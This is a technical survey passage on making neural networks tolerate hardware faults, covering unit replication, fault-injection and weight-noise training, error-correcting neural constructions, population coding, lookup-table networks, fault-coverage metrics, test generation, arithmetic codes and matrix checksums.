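One method copies a trained network's hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, to make g identical groups. Each output unit adds up the contributions of all g groups, and the designer multiplies its bias by g to keep it in proportion. If one group and the original bias give an output unit a net input of I, then g groups and the scaled bias give it gI. The sign is the same, so the fault-free answer does not change, but a fault now has to outweigh several groups to change it.

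Suppose each group contributes I = 0.5 to the sum and a fault shifts the sum by −0.8. One group alone would give −0.3, which is the wrong answer, but two groups give 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is right. The network needs no separate circuit to compare the copies, because the output unit already adds up its inputs.

### Why two copies are not enough

Phatak and Koren proved that fewer than three copies cannot tolerate all possible single faults. The proof depends on essential links, which are links into an output unit that make at least one answer wrong if cut.

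Take an input for which I is positive and cutting the link gives the wrong answer. If the link contributes c, the cut leaves I − c. This has to be negative, so c is greater than I. Now suppose the weight sticks at the opposite end of its range. No healthy weight is larger than W, so the link contributes −c or less, and the net input of its group is at most

I − 2c < I − 2I = −I

One healthy copy adds I, which leaves the total below zero, so two copies give the wrong answer. A third copy adds another I and can make the total positive, but only if the faulty link was not too important to begin with. If w is the healthy weight, the number of groups has to satisfy

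g > (c/I) · (1 + W/|w|)

| Contribution of the link, c/I | Range compared with the weight, W/\|w\| | Groups needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 5 |

The network works without the link in the last row, but that link still requires five groups, because a fault that moves a small weight to the end of a wide range can do more harm than the loss of a large weight.

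The proof does not apply to a network without essential links, such as one whose training has spread the work widely enough. But many networks are far from this state. In Phatak and Koren's simulations, the number of copies needed for complete tolerance depended on the problem and was usually much higher than three.

They concluded that triple modular redundancy is the best route to complete tolerance for most networks. This older method runs three complete copies of the network and takes a majority vote on their answers. A faulty copy has only one vote however wrong its sum is, so the size of W no longer matters. The method needs three times the hardware plus a voter, which can also fail. Disagreement between the copies indicates a fault, so the vote also serves as a run-time check.

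Partial tolerance requires much less redundancy. The benchmark networks tolerated a good share of the single faults without any copies, and they degraded gracefully. The first replication brought the largest improvement, and each further one added less. By the sums above, a second group neutralises every fault whose effect lies between I and 2I, and a third neutralises those between 2I and 3I. If large effects are rarer than small ones, each new group has fewer faults left to neutralise, which may explain the smaller gains.

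Phatak and Koren also tested whether they could measure partial tolerance without trying every link. Estimates from a small random fraction of the links were very close to the results of exhaustive testing. For a fixed fraction, the estimates became more accurate as the networks grew, as expected with larger samples. A 5 per cent sample of 1,000 links contains 50 links and has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, while the same fraction of 100,000 links contains 5,000 and has a margin of up to 1.4 points. A random sample cannot show that a network is completely tolerant.

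### Copying only what matters

A designer who accepts partial tolerance need not copy the whole network. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest measuring how sensitive the network is to each unit and link, and copying only the critical ones. Without such measurements, they suggest copying the parts with the largest weights, especially near the output.

Their Addition-Deletion algorithm works step by step, removing units that contribute nothing to fault tolerance and adding units in a way that is certain to improve it. A simple way to add a unit safely is to split an existing one into two copies and halve their outgoing weights. If the original contributed 0.6, each copy contributes 0.3. The network computes the same function as before, but losing one copy removes 0.3 instead of 0.6.

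Splitting helps less against a weight stuck at the end of its range, W. The faulty weight can take the value W however small it was before, unless the designer also reduces the range. Phatak and Koren's copies keep their full weights, so adding copies increases the sum from the healthy ones while W stays the same.

### Training with faults

Changing how a network is trained can improve its fault tolerance without adding hardware to the finished network. In 1990, Sequin and Clay proposed introducing faults during training. At each step, the computer picks a part of the network at random, gives it a faulty value, adjusts the weights and then restores the part.

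Suppose two hidden units together produce an output of 0.1, and training silences one of them at random. The average squared error is 0.0025 if they contribute 0.05 each but about 8.7 if they contribute 3.0 and −2.9, so gradient descent favours the even split.

*Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks* reports that training with intermittent, random faults can greatly improve tolerance. But tolerance differed markedly between multilayer perceptrons and radial basis function networks, and it also depended on the initial weights. Designers therefore need to test the finished network as well.

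Random selection may also leave some faults out of training for many steps. Arad and El-Amawy (1994), in *Robust fault tolerant training of feedforward neural networks*, include every case of a single faulty hidden unit in each weight update. They report very robust networks, but the method requires a lot of computation. With 100 hidden units, each update must account for 100 damaged networks as well as the healthy one.

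Another approach makes tolerance a condition that the weights must meet. Neti, Schneider and Young (1992), in *Maximally fault tolerant neural networks*, used it for a network that models how the auditory system locates a sound from the way the outer ear filters it. In simplified form, the problem is to find weights that

minimise L, subject to Lᵢ ≤ a set limit for every hidden unit i

where L is the loss of the healthy network and Lᵢ the loss when unit i has failed. Fault injection merely makes large losses less likely, whereas any solution to this problem respects the limit for every listed fault, at least on the training examples. The computer has to solve a large nonlinear optimisation problem with at least one condition per hidden unit, and a solution may not exist if the limit is too strict. Neti and colleagues did find solutions for their task, and these solutions also generalised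 better to new examples than networks from ordinary backpropagation.

Later research applies the same idea to low-precision networks. *FAT* (2020) models hardware errors during the training of networks with quantised weights, which are stored as small integers. It argues for this approach on the grounds that safety-critical systems often have tight limits on power and speed, which redundant hardware makes harder to meet.

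### Noise in the weights

Training can improve tolerance even without simulating complete failures. In *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, Murray and Edwards changed every weight by a small random percentage during training. They explained the benefit with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point using its slope and curvature there.

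Let o be the output, t the target and δᵢ the random change in weight wᵢ. To second order, the noisy output is

o + Σ δᵢ · ∂o/∂wᵢ + ½ ΣΣ δᵢδⱼ · ∂²o/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ

The noise is proportional to the weight, so δᵢ has an average of zero and a variance of σ²wᵢ². Putting the noisy output into the squared loss ½(o − t)² and averaging over the noise leaves two extra terms:

½(o − t)² + ½σ² Σ wᵢ² · [ (∂o/∂wᵢ)² + (o − t) · ∂²o/∂wᵢ² ]

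The first extra term penalizes sensitivity and is large when the output depends strongly on a few weights. The second term can be positive or negative and fades as the output approaches the target. Murray and Edwards expected it to guide early training towards promising weights.

The penalty is easiest to interpret for a linear output unit that sums the products wᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ is the output of hidden unit i. For this unit, ∂o/∂wᵢ equals hᵢ, so the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared contributions, Σ(wᵢhᵢ)². This sum is 1 if one unit contributes the whole of an output of 1, but 0.1 if ten units contribute 0.1 each. Losing a weight changes the output by wᵢhᵢ, so training with noise of a few per cent also protects the network against the complete loss of a weight.

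For weights into a hidden layer, ∂o/∂wᵢ also contains the slope of the hidden unit. The penalty therefore favours units that are firmly on or off, because their slope is near zero and small errors barely change their output. In these layers, the expansion is not accurate for a change as large as losing a weight completely, so the argument is only a guide.

Murray and Edwards tested the method on two tasks. The first was to detect whether a 16 × 16 section of a face photograph showed an eye, and the second was to recognise the 26 letters of the alphabet from 25 binary pixels. They trained 35 networks at each noise level, with up to 40 per cent noise at the start and 1 per cent at the end. They kept the networks small to remove some of their natural redundancy.

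They then removed up to a quarter of the weights at random. On both tasks, the networks trained with noise kept more of their accuracy. This test used the training examples, but the eye detector also improved on new faces, from 67.9 per cent correct without noise to 75.4 per cent with the highest noise level. Murray and Edwards mention that Sequin and Clay also noticed better generalisation after training with faults.

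Noise of up to about 30 per cent also shortened the letter network's training, on average over 1,000 random starts. Above that level, training became chaotic. At the highest noise levels, the approximation behind the formula also broke down, although the measured tolerance continued to improve.

The later theory of random crashes leads to a similar penalty. The variance formula of El-Mhamdi and colleagues has the same form as the sensitivity penalty but uses unit outputs in place of weights. C4DT's *Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit*, a project page about this work, describes a penalty based on the theory. This penalty makes networks more robust to failed units without injecting faults during training.

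### Protection against the wrong fault

Training for one kind of fault may not improve tolerance of another, and may reduce it. Murray and Edwards tested only the removal of weights. Their training noise is proportional to each weight, so a weight of zero gets no noise, and the resulting penalty doesn't account for how much the output would change if that weight jumped to W.

Spreading the computation can even increase this danger, as Carter and colleagues found with saturated weights in CMAC networks. *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs* (Clay and Sequin, 1991) likewise points out that a failed hidden unit can cause much larger errors than the loss of its contribution would. Training only with silent units does not prepare a network for units stuck at full output.

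Robustness to altered inputs does not carry over to faulty weights either. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) studied adversarial training, in which a network learns from images slightly altered to cause mistakes. They trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits with and without such images, then set growing shares of its weights to zero. The adversarially trained version withstood altered images but lost accuracy at lower fault rates than the ordinary one, and the gap became noticeable once more than 20 per cent of the weights had failed.

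They suggest that adversarial training places the boundaries between classes where faults easily disturb them. Their experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not test it directly.

In the same experiment, Dangarikar and Merkel examined pruning, which removes the smallest weights to save memory and energy. Pruning might make a network more fragile because every remaining weight matters more. They removed up to 80 per cent of the weights, retrained the network and then disabled 40 per cent of those left.

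| Weights removed by pruning | Accuracy without faults | Accuracy with 40% of the remaining weights at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 70.4% ± 31.1 |
| 20% | 98.4% | 80.9% ± 13.8 |
| 40% | 98.3% | 93.6% ± 1.4 |
| 60% | 98.4% | 89.1% ± 7.0 |
| 80% | 98.3% | 72.4% ± 17.0 |

These results show no steady trend, and the variation between the five runs at each level is too large to identify the best level. They are consistent with the older finding that the weights or units ordinary training leaves idle add little protection. However, the fault rates are percentages of the remaining weights, so 40 per cent of the weights in the most heavily pruned network is only 8 per cent of the original number. On hardware where each stored weight has the same chance of failing, the pruned network would have fewer faults in total.

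### Reliable networks from unreliable neurons

Copies and training both reduce the effect of a limited number of faults. But when every part can fail, the number of faults grows with the network, which raises the question of whether a very large network can be reliable at all. In the 1950s, John von Neumann showed that it can for networks of logic gates, which compute with the values 0 and 1. If each gate fails with a probability below a certain threshold, designers can combine enough faulty gates to make any computation as reliable as they like.

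Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes*, proved a similar theorem for neurons. Each connection fails with probability p and then sends 0, and each neuron's output also carries Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If p and σ are both below certain thresholds, a network of such neurons can compute any logical formula with N gates and an error probability of at most ε. The number of neurons it needs grows as

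N · polylog(N/ε)

where polylog means a power of the logarithm. Extra reliability is therefore fairly cheap in large networks, though the constant factors can be enormous.

For failed connections alone, the construction resembles repeated triple redundancy. A bundle of three neurons carries each value, and the next stage takes the median of the three. If the values should all be 5 and one has dropped to 0, the median is still 5. The median circuit is itself made of faulty neurons, four rectified linear units per median:

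x = f(a − b)

y = f(−a + c + x)

z = f(b − c + x)

median = f(a + b − c + y − z)

where a, b and c are the three values and f is the rectified linear function. To gain more reliability, the designer replaces every neuron in this arrangement with another copy of the arrangement, and repeats the step as often as necessary. In simulations, it worked as long as each neuron failed less than about 3.72 per cent of the time. Above that threshold, the added neurons introduce more errors than they correct.

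Below the threshold, each repetition roughly squares the ratio of the failure rate to the threshold. For an initial failure rate of 1 per cent, the standard approximation gives about 0.27 per cent after one repetition, 0.02 per cent after two and one in a million after three. Each repetition replaces every neuron with 21, so three repetitions use 9,261 neurons in place of one.

Gaussian noise is harder to remove because it disturbs every neuron a little. Averaging N copies reduces it only by a factor of √N, so cutting the noise to a hundredth takes 10,000 copies. Zlokapa and colleagues instead use the grid code, which neuroscientists discovered in the cells that record an animal's position. It represents a number x by several phases,

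φⱼ = x/λⱼ mod 1

where "mod 1" keeps only the part after the decimal point and the λⱼ are whole numbers with no common factor. With λ equal to 3, 5 and 7, the number 8 has the phases 2/3, 3/5 and 1/7. Every whole number from 0 to 104 has its own set of phases. A network that uses only a few of these numbers can correct disturbed phases, because they usually remain closest to the right set.

To read the number, the decoder calculates for every permitted value xₖ

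Σ cos(2π(xₖ/λⱼ − φⱼ))

and picks the value with the highest sum. For the right value, each cosine is near 1 and the sum grows in proportion to the number of phases M. For a wrong value, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the sum typically grows only like √M. With enough phases, the right value stands out however strong the noise. The required M is proportional to log(1/ε), so reducing the error probability from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent only about doubles it. It also grows exponentially with σ², which makes strong noise very expensive.

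Zlokapa and colleagues then combined the two kinds of error in a neural version of the NAND gate, which can be used to build any logic circuit. Evans and Pippenger had earlier proved that formulas of NAND gates can be made reliable if each gate fails less than about 8.9 per cent of the time. With 10 phases and 3,000 copies of each phase, simulated neural gates stayed below this limit up to about p = 0.7 and σ = 1.4. Estimates for biological neurons are around 0.5 for both. Averaging over thousands of copies lets each gate tolerate a failure rate of 70 per cent, whereas the median method fails above 3.72 per cent.

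The theorem shows that reliable neural computation is possible under strong assumptions: all failures are independent, a failed connection sends 0, and the stored weights are exact. A broken multiplier shared by thousands of neurons would violate the first assumption, and a weight stuck at W would violate the other two. The designer also sets the weights to compute a known formula, so the theorem does not cover networks that get their weights from training. Zlokapa and colleagues leave open whether the brain computes this way.

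### Many output neurons instead of one

Population coding, a simpler method borrowed from biology, spreads the answer over many output neurons to protect against output failures, which copying the hidden units cannot do. *Population coding to improve fault tolerance of neuromorphic networks in regression tasks* (Gleyo and Girau, 2026) tested it in spiking networks that predict a number. Each output neuron has a preferred value and fires most when the answer is close to it. A decoder then finds the number whose ideal firing pattern has the smallest sum of squared differences from the observed pattern.

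They compared networks with 50 output neurons against networks with one, all with hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons. They trained each design 25 times and tested each trained network with 50 random sets of faults. The table shows the root-mean-square error without faults and with 10 per cent of the neurons dead or saturated.

| Prediction task | One output: no faults | One output: dead | One output: saturated | Population: no faults | Population: dead | Population: saturated |
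|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use of buildings | 0.84 | 4.82 | 9.04 | 0.55 | 1.21 | 5.18 |
| Fuel economy of cars | 2.54 | 5.30 | 8.86 | 2.46 | 2.79 | 5.29 |
| Wine quality | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.87 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 1.11 |
| Age of abalone | 2.14 | 3.15 | 4.36 | 2.11 | 3.00 | 4.10 |
| California house prices | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.38 |

The population of output neurons reduced the damage greatly on three tasks, slightly on the abalone task and not at all on house prices. Part of the gain probably comes from removing a single point of failure. When 10 per cent of the neurons are faulty, the simpler network's only output neuron is faulty in about one test in ten. On another task, predicting the strength of concrete, a population of 50 was not clearly better than one of 25. The range of values each neuron responded to mattered more than the size of the population.

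The decoder is as important as the number of neurons. A simpler decoder, which returns the preferred value of the most active neuron, tolerated dead neurons reasonably well. When an output neuron is saturated, this decoder tends to return that neuron's preferred value whatever the input, and in most of these tests it did worse than the network with a single output. Gleyo and Girau inject faults only into neurons, so they assume that the decoder works.

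### Tables instead of weights

A designer can also limit the damage by choosing a different kind of unit. *From Arithmetic to Logic* examines networks whose units are small lookup tables. A unit with K binary inputs stores 2ᴷ bits, one for each combination of inputs. With K = 6, flipping a stored bit changes the unit's output for only one of the 64 combinations. In an ordinary network, flipping a bit of a weight affects every input for which that connection is active, and the error can be very large.

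The study flipped random bits in networks built for small devices to recognise images and spoken keywords and detect unusual sounds. With 10 per cent of all stored bits flipped, the lookup networks lost about 2 per cent accuracy, and with 20 per cent flipped they lost about 8 per cent. With 1 per cent flipped, the first rate tested, the floating-point networks were no more accurate than guessing.

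In another of the study's experiments, wider networks failed sooner, which seems to contradict the case for redundancy, but they also received more faults. At a rate of one flip per 100,000 bits, a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden units lost nearly 40 per cent accuracy, while one with 64 units was hardly affected. The larger network stores about 26 million bits and so receives about 260 flips, compared with 16 in the smaller one. Likewise, three copies of a network contain about three times as many faults as one, so copying helps only if the design neutralises faults faster than it adds them.

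Networks with at least 90 per cent of their connections removed consistently withstood bit flips better than dense networks that took up the same storage. Dangarikar and Merkel found no such benefit from pruning, but they simulated faults by setting weights to zero, which never produces the huge values that exponent flips cause.

*From Arithmetic to Logic* assumes that bits flip independently. It notes that a failed memory line could do more harm than its formulas predict, because it corrupts many neighbouring bits at once. Most of the evidence that lookup networks work also comes from small tasks. Hybrids that combine tables with ordinary weights exist for larger image models, but current results do not show that tables alone can replace a large convolutional network or a language model.

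## What does fault coverage mean, and how much of it can be claimed?

Extra copies and special training protect a network against the faults its designer had in mind. Engineers often summarise this protection as a single percentage called fault coverage. The term can mean any of four quantities, and a system can reach 99 per cent on one and do badly on the others.

### Four quantities with one name

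In the table, Φ is the set of faults in a fault model and X is the set of assumptions behind a design.

| Quantity | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Model coverage | share of real faults that the fault model represents | P(fault is in Φ, given that a real fault occurs) |
| Test coverage | share of modelled faults that a set of test inputs reveals | faults in Φ revealed / all faults in Φ |
| Mechanism coverage | probability that a mechanism detects or recovers from a fault | c = P(fault handled, given that it has occurred) |
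| Assumption coverage | probability that the design's assumptions hold in the real system | P(X) |

Suppose a set of test inputs reveals 99 per cent of the stuck-at faults in a fault model, and the model represents 70 per cent of real defects. If the faults the tests reveal and those they miss occur in the same proportions in practice as in the model, the tests find 0.7 × 0.99, or 69 per cent, of the real defects, plus an unknown share of the rest. Reporting this result as "99 per cent of defects" confuses test coverage with the share of real defects found. Model coverage can be very low. In the GPU simulations by Tung and colleagues, a model that flips one bit of a result would represent at most about a fifth of the wrong values.

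A good test can also be useless for detecting errors at run time. If a test that reveals 99 per cent of the modelled permanent faults runs once a day, it will miss a particle strike that corrupts a single multiplication between runs.

A mechanism can work perfectly in a system whose assumptions are false. For example, majority voting among three copies assumes that the copies fail independently, but a shared compiler bug violates that assumption.

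### Why imperfect recovery wastes redundancy

Mechanism coverage has a surprisingly large effect on redundant systems. Take two units that each survive a mission with probability r = 0.99, and suppose that either is sufficient. When one fails, the system has to notice, disconnect it and continue with the other, which succeeds with probability c. The probability that the system survives is

R = r² + 2c · r(1 − r)

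With c = 1, this gives 0.9801 + 0.0198 = 0.9999, so the probability of failure is 0.0001. Malaiya (2020), in *Reliability Analysis*, gets the same result for ideal parallel units from 1 − (1 − r)². With c = 0.9, R falls to 0.9979 and the probability of failure is about 0.0021, roughly 21 times as high.

| Recovery coverage c | Failure probability, two units | Failure probability, three units |
|---|---|---|
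| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.999 | 0.00012 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 0.9 | 0.0021 | 0.0030 |
| 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.0149 |

At coverage c = 0.5, two units fail as often as one. A third unit helps only if c is above about 0.99, because it also adds another part whose failure can bring down the system. *Imperfect Fault Coverage* describes how a fault that the system doesn't detect or isolate can spread from one component to the rest while healthy spares go unused. Reliability engineers have recognised the problem since 1969.

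Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, point out that failures of this type are normally far more common than failures from running out of spares, especially on short missions. In the example with two units and c = 0.9, these failures account for 95 per cent of the total.

A system that suspects a transient fault can retry the operation instead of discarding the component. According to Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, this may make the system less reliable unless error detection is nearly perfect, because the fault may still be there and the next error may go undetected.

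Arlat and colleagues estimate c by injecting faults and recording whether each one became active, whether the system signalled an error and whether correct service continued. This estimate also depends on the denominator. Suppose 400 of 1,000 injected faults never become active and the system handles 540 of the other 600. The coverage of active faults is 90 per cent. Dividing by all the injections gives 54 per cent, and counting the inactive faults as successes gives 94 per cent.

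They also treat coverage as a function of time, C(t), the probability that the system has handled a fault within time t. Because every experiment must end, a fault that the system would have handled later counts as a miss, so the estimate of final coverage is pessimistic. For a controller with a deadline, however, the relevant value is C at the deadline.

### How likely are the assumptions?

Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, presents a formula for assumption coverage that he first published in 1992:

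P(property holds in the real system) = P(property holds, given X) × P(X) + ε

The property might be "the system gives correct answers throughout the mission". A mathematical proof can bring the first factor to 1, but P(X) still limits what the designer can claim. ε is the chance that the system works even though an assumption is false, and a designer can seldom rely on that chance.

Weaker assumptions are more likely to hold, but they usually require more hardware. Powell compares systems that assume faulty computers simply stop with systems that allow them to behave arbitrarily. To tolerate k faulty computers, the system needs k + 1 computers under the first assumption and 3k + 1 under the second. In his example, each computer fails on average once in five years and a mission lasts ten hours. Let p be the share of failures in which the computer really does stop. The failure probabilities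 are approximately as follows:

| Design | Computers | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9999 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes stopping, tolerates 1 | 2 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Assumes stopping, tolerates 2 | 3 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Allows anything, tolerates 1 | 4 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Allows anything, tolerates 2 | 7 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

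Neither assumption about how computers fail is always better. If a failing computer stops with probability p = 0.9999, two computers that are assumed to stop are more reliable than four that may do anything, because four have more opportunities to fail. But three computers that are assumed to stop match seven that may do anything only if p is at least about 0.9999994. Confirming that value by experiment, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about five million failures in which the computer stopped every time. A thousand such failures would support only p > 0.997.

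El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bounds involve the same choice. Their bound for crashed units holds only if the next layer receives zero from a faulty unit, which would not have been true on May and Hammerstrom's wafer.

### Which faults should a test reveal?

For most digital circuits, any wrong output bit is an error, so a test that exposes one has detected a fault. In neural networks, many faults change internal values, or even the exact output scores, without changing a single decision. Counting all of these faults makes a useful test's coverage look low, so testers often count only critical faults. *SpikeFI*, for example, labels a fault critical if it reduces accuracy by more than a user-chosen tolerance.

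Suppose a model contains 10,000 faults. Of these, 2,000 change at least one answer on a large set of images, and 500 of those lower accuracy by more than one percentage point. A short test reveals 900 of the 2,000, including 490 of the 500.

| Faults counted | Number | Revealed | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All modelled faults | 10,000 | 900 | 9% |
| Faults that change any answer | 2,000 | 900 | 45% |
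| Faults that cost more than one point of accuracy | 500 | 490 | 98% |

All three percentages describe the same test. A claim of 98 per cent is reasonable if it is reported with the tolerance and the set of images. Even then, a fault that causes errors only on a rare but important type of image may count as benign, and two faults that are benign separately may be critical together. The mutation score for software faults has a similar weakness, because it counts only the mistakes that the training data can reveal.

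### Generating test inputs

The most direct approach checks one connection at a time. Krcma, Kotasek and Lojda, in *Detecting hard synapses faults in artificial neural networks*, describe a method for reconfigurable chips, whose weights a tester can change. It works as follows:

1. Choose a path from an input to an output that passes through the connection under test.
2. Keep the weight of that connection, set the other weights on the path to 1, and set all weights outside the path to a chosen value Ω.
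3. Apply one value to the input at the start of the path and another to all the other inputs.
4. Calculate what the output should be and compare it with the actual output.
5. If they differ, repeat the test on other paths through the same connection, and mark the connection as faulty if every path gives a wrong output.

The main obstacle to detecting faults is saturation. If a fault shifts the sum of a logistic unit from 10 to 12, the output rises by only about 0.00004, and later layers may mask even that change. If the hardware can replace the logistic function with f(s) = s during the test, the output changes by the full 2.

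Krcma and colleagues tested the version that keeps the logistic function on a network with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, and 2 outputs. They ran 100 trials per setting and injected one random fault in each trial. With Ω = −0.1 and negative values on the other inputs, the method detected 93 to 100 of the 100 faults. With zeros on those inputs, it detected 61 to 85, partly because a logistic unit that receives 0 outputs 0.5, which pushes later units towards saturation.

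With Ω = 0, the results ranged from 0 to 100 depending on the input values, but 31 of the 40 results are identical to those for Ω = −1, which suggests a copying error. The researchers also saw false positives, in which a fault elsewhere saturated the output and made a healthy connection look faulty, but they did not measure how often this happened. So 100 per cent coverage does not show that the method identifies the right connection.

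Most users cannot rewrite the weights for every test, so other methods look for inputs that expose faults in the finished network. One method is to choose existing examples close to a boundary between classes, as El-Sayed, Spyrou and colleagues (2023) did for spiking networks in *Compact Functional Testing for Neuromorphic Computing Circuits*. If the winning output neuron fires 21 times and the runner-up 20, a small disturbance can change the answer, but it would go unnoticed if they fired 40 and 5 times. About ten well-chosen examples gave near-perfect coverage of the faults that affect accuracy.

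Newly generated inputs can be better tests than any in the data. *Minimum Time Maximum Fault Coverage Testing of Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2024) describes an algorithm that adjusts an input step by step, much as training adjusts weights. Its loss functions favor inputs that activate faults and carry the effects to the output. The algorithm doesn't have to simulate each fault along the way, so generating a test takes hours instead of days. The finished test reaches near-perfect coverage on three benchmarks. It lasts only as long as a few ordinary examples, so a device could also run it while in service.

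Ahmed and Tahoori (2023), in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, reduce the test to a single input. They designed it for chips that store weights as the electrical conductance of memristors, tiny devices in which up to 10 per cent of cells can be stuck. They optimise the input so that the scores of a healthy network have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The test then measures how far the actual scores depart from that distribution. If their mean is μ and their variance σ², and both distributions are Gaussian, the distance is

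D = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

D is near 0 for a healthy network and 0.125 if the mean shifts to 0.5. The test reports a fault if D exceeds a threshold. A low threshold catches smaller faults but also rejects chips with harmless variations.

Ahmed and Tahoori report 100 per cent coverage for networks with up to 201 layers, using 0.0123 megabytes of storage. They set the severity as a percentage of faults and repeatedly inject faults at random. Many simultaneous faults shift the scores more than a single fault does, so this result is not comparable with single-fault coverage. They also assume that faults do not affect the circuits that convert the analog results into digital numbers.

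### Codes and signatures

A transient fault can come and go between two tests, so detecting it requires checking the normal computation as it runs. Running a second copy and comparing the results is simple but roughly doubles the hardware. Demidenko and Piuri (2002), in *Concurrent diagnosis in digital implementations of neural networks*, use arithmetic codes, which need less hardware.

An AN code multiplies every number by a constant A, usually 3. A weight of 5 becomes 15, and multiplying it by an input of 4 gives 60. Dividing by 3 recovers the right product, 20. If a fault adds 8 to the result, 68 divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, which reveals the error. A power of two is never divisible by 3, so the check catches every error of ±2ᵏ.

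A circuit that encodes numbers by multiplying them by 3 and checks that results are divisible by 3 misses errors that are multiples of 3. Simultaneous errors of +2 and +4 turn 60, which encodes 20, into 66, which the circuit accepts and decodes as 22. If errors had random sizes, about a third would escape detection. The circuit therefore has a coverage of 100 per cent for errors of ±2ᵏ and about 67 per cent for random errors, so a designer who quotes the higher figure also has to justify assuming that all errors have that form.

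A wrong weight can go undetected for a while even if the change is a power of two. Suppose the coded weight 15 becomes 14. With an input of 6, the product is 84, which is a multiple of 3, so the check misses the fault. It will detect the fault as soon as an input is not divisible by 3. Demidenko and Piuri solve this problem by adding a constant B to the coded numbers. If both inputs and weights use this AN + B code, it detects all single errors in arithmetic units, weight storage and connections.

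Residue codes leave each number unchanged and store with it the remainder after division by a base, here 3. A small separate circuit does the same arithmetic on the remainders. For 17 × 5, both remainders are 2, so the circuit computes 2 × 2 = 4, which leaves a remainder of 1. The main result, 85, also leaves a remainder of 1, so the check finds no error. Residue codes take slightly more chip area than AN codes but are faster, because AN codes make the numbers longer. For both codes, a base of 3 is enough to detect single errors in the arithmetic. AN codes usually cannot check the network's nonlinear function.

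To find which neuron caused an error after detecting it, Demidenko and Piuri's design uses a shift register, a chain of memory cells with feedback, to compress the error signals of each layer's neurons into a short word called a signature. Wrong values can also corrupt the signatures of later layers, so among the layers with wrong signatures, the one nearest the input contains the faulty neuron. That layer's signature identifies the neuron, and the system can switch in a spare. The basic scheme assumes that only one neuron is faulty.

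### Row and column checksums

Most of the work in a modern network is matrix multiplication, and checksums can verify a whole product at once. This method is called algorithm-based fault tolerance. Take the product

| W | | X | | Y = WX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1  2 | × | 5  6 | = | 19  22 |
| 3  4 | | 7  8 | | 43  50 |

The column sums of W are 4 and 6. Multiplying them by X gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, which should equal the column sums of Y. They do, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. Similarly, the row sums of X are 11 and 15, and multiplying W by them gives 41 and 93, the row sums of Y.

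Suppose a fault changes 43 to 47. The first column adds up to 66 instead of 62, and the second row to 97 instead of 93. The error must lie where that column and row cross, and subtracting 4 corrects it. Errors of +4 and −4 in the same column cancel in the column sum, but both row sums are still wrong. If the four entries are wrong by +4, −4, −4 and +4, every row and column adds up correctly and the check misses the errors.

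A column check adds proportionally less computation as the matrices grow. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, and the check adds n², which is 0.4 per cent more for n = 256. But the check covers only the multiplication. If a weight changes in memory before the chip calculates the column sums, both sides of the comparison use the wrong weight, so the check does not detect the error.

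Rounding causes false alarms. In floating-point arithmetic, adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results, so the comparison needs a tolerance. If a chip checks a million products per second and one check in a billion raises a false alarm, there will be a false alarm about every 17 minutes. If real errors occurred once in 1,200 hours, the median rate among the defective processors in the study by Mitra and colleagues, there would be about 4,300 false alarms for every real error. Even such a low false-alarm rate per check can cause long delays if every alarm stops the computation.

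### Ignoring harmless errors

*ReaLM* starts from a related problem in language models, where a real error may not be worth correcting. The method is for chips that run at reduced voltage to save energy. The lower voltage makes some calculations finish too late, which corrupts their results. Multiplications use 8-bit integers and the sums have 32 bits, so the checksums involve no rounding. A conventional checksum system recalculates after every detected error, which can use up the energy that the low voltage saves.

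The *ReaLM* circuit compares each column sum with its expected value and adds up the differences to get a total deviation D. It then counts only columns whose difference exceeds a threshold, given on a logarithmic scale by

b − (a − 1) · log₂ D

If the count exceeds a second threshold, the chip repeats the whole multiplication at normal voltage. The designers fitted a, b and the second threshold to fault injection results, allowing a small loss of quality. Parts of the model that can tolerate either a few huge errors or many tiny ones need recalculation only when at least a moderate number of sizeable errors occur together.

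On a simulated array of 256 × 256 multipliers, the circuit added about 1.4 per cent to the area and 1.8 per cent to the power. In one component of the small language model OPT-1.3B, lowering the voltage from 0.9 to 0.72 volts without protection raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 18.54. With *ReaLM* the increase was 0.29, and total energy was 23 per cent lower than with earlier methods. Savings reached 36 per cent in another component but only about 3 per cent in the sensitive components whose results go straight into normalisation.

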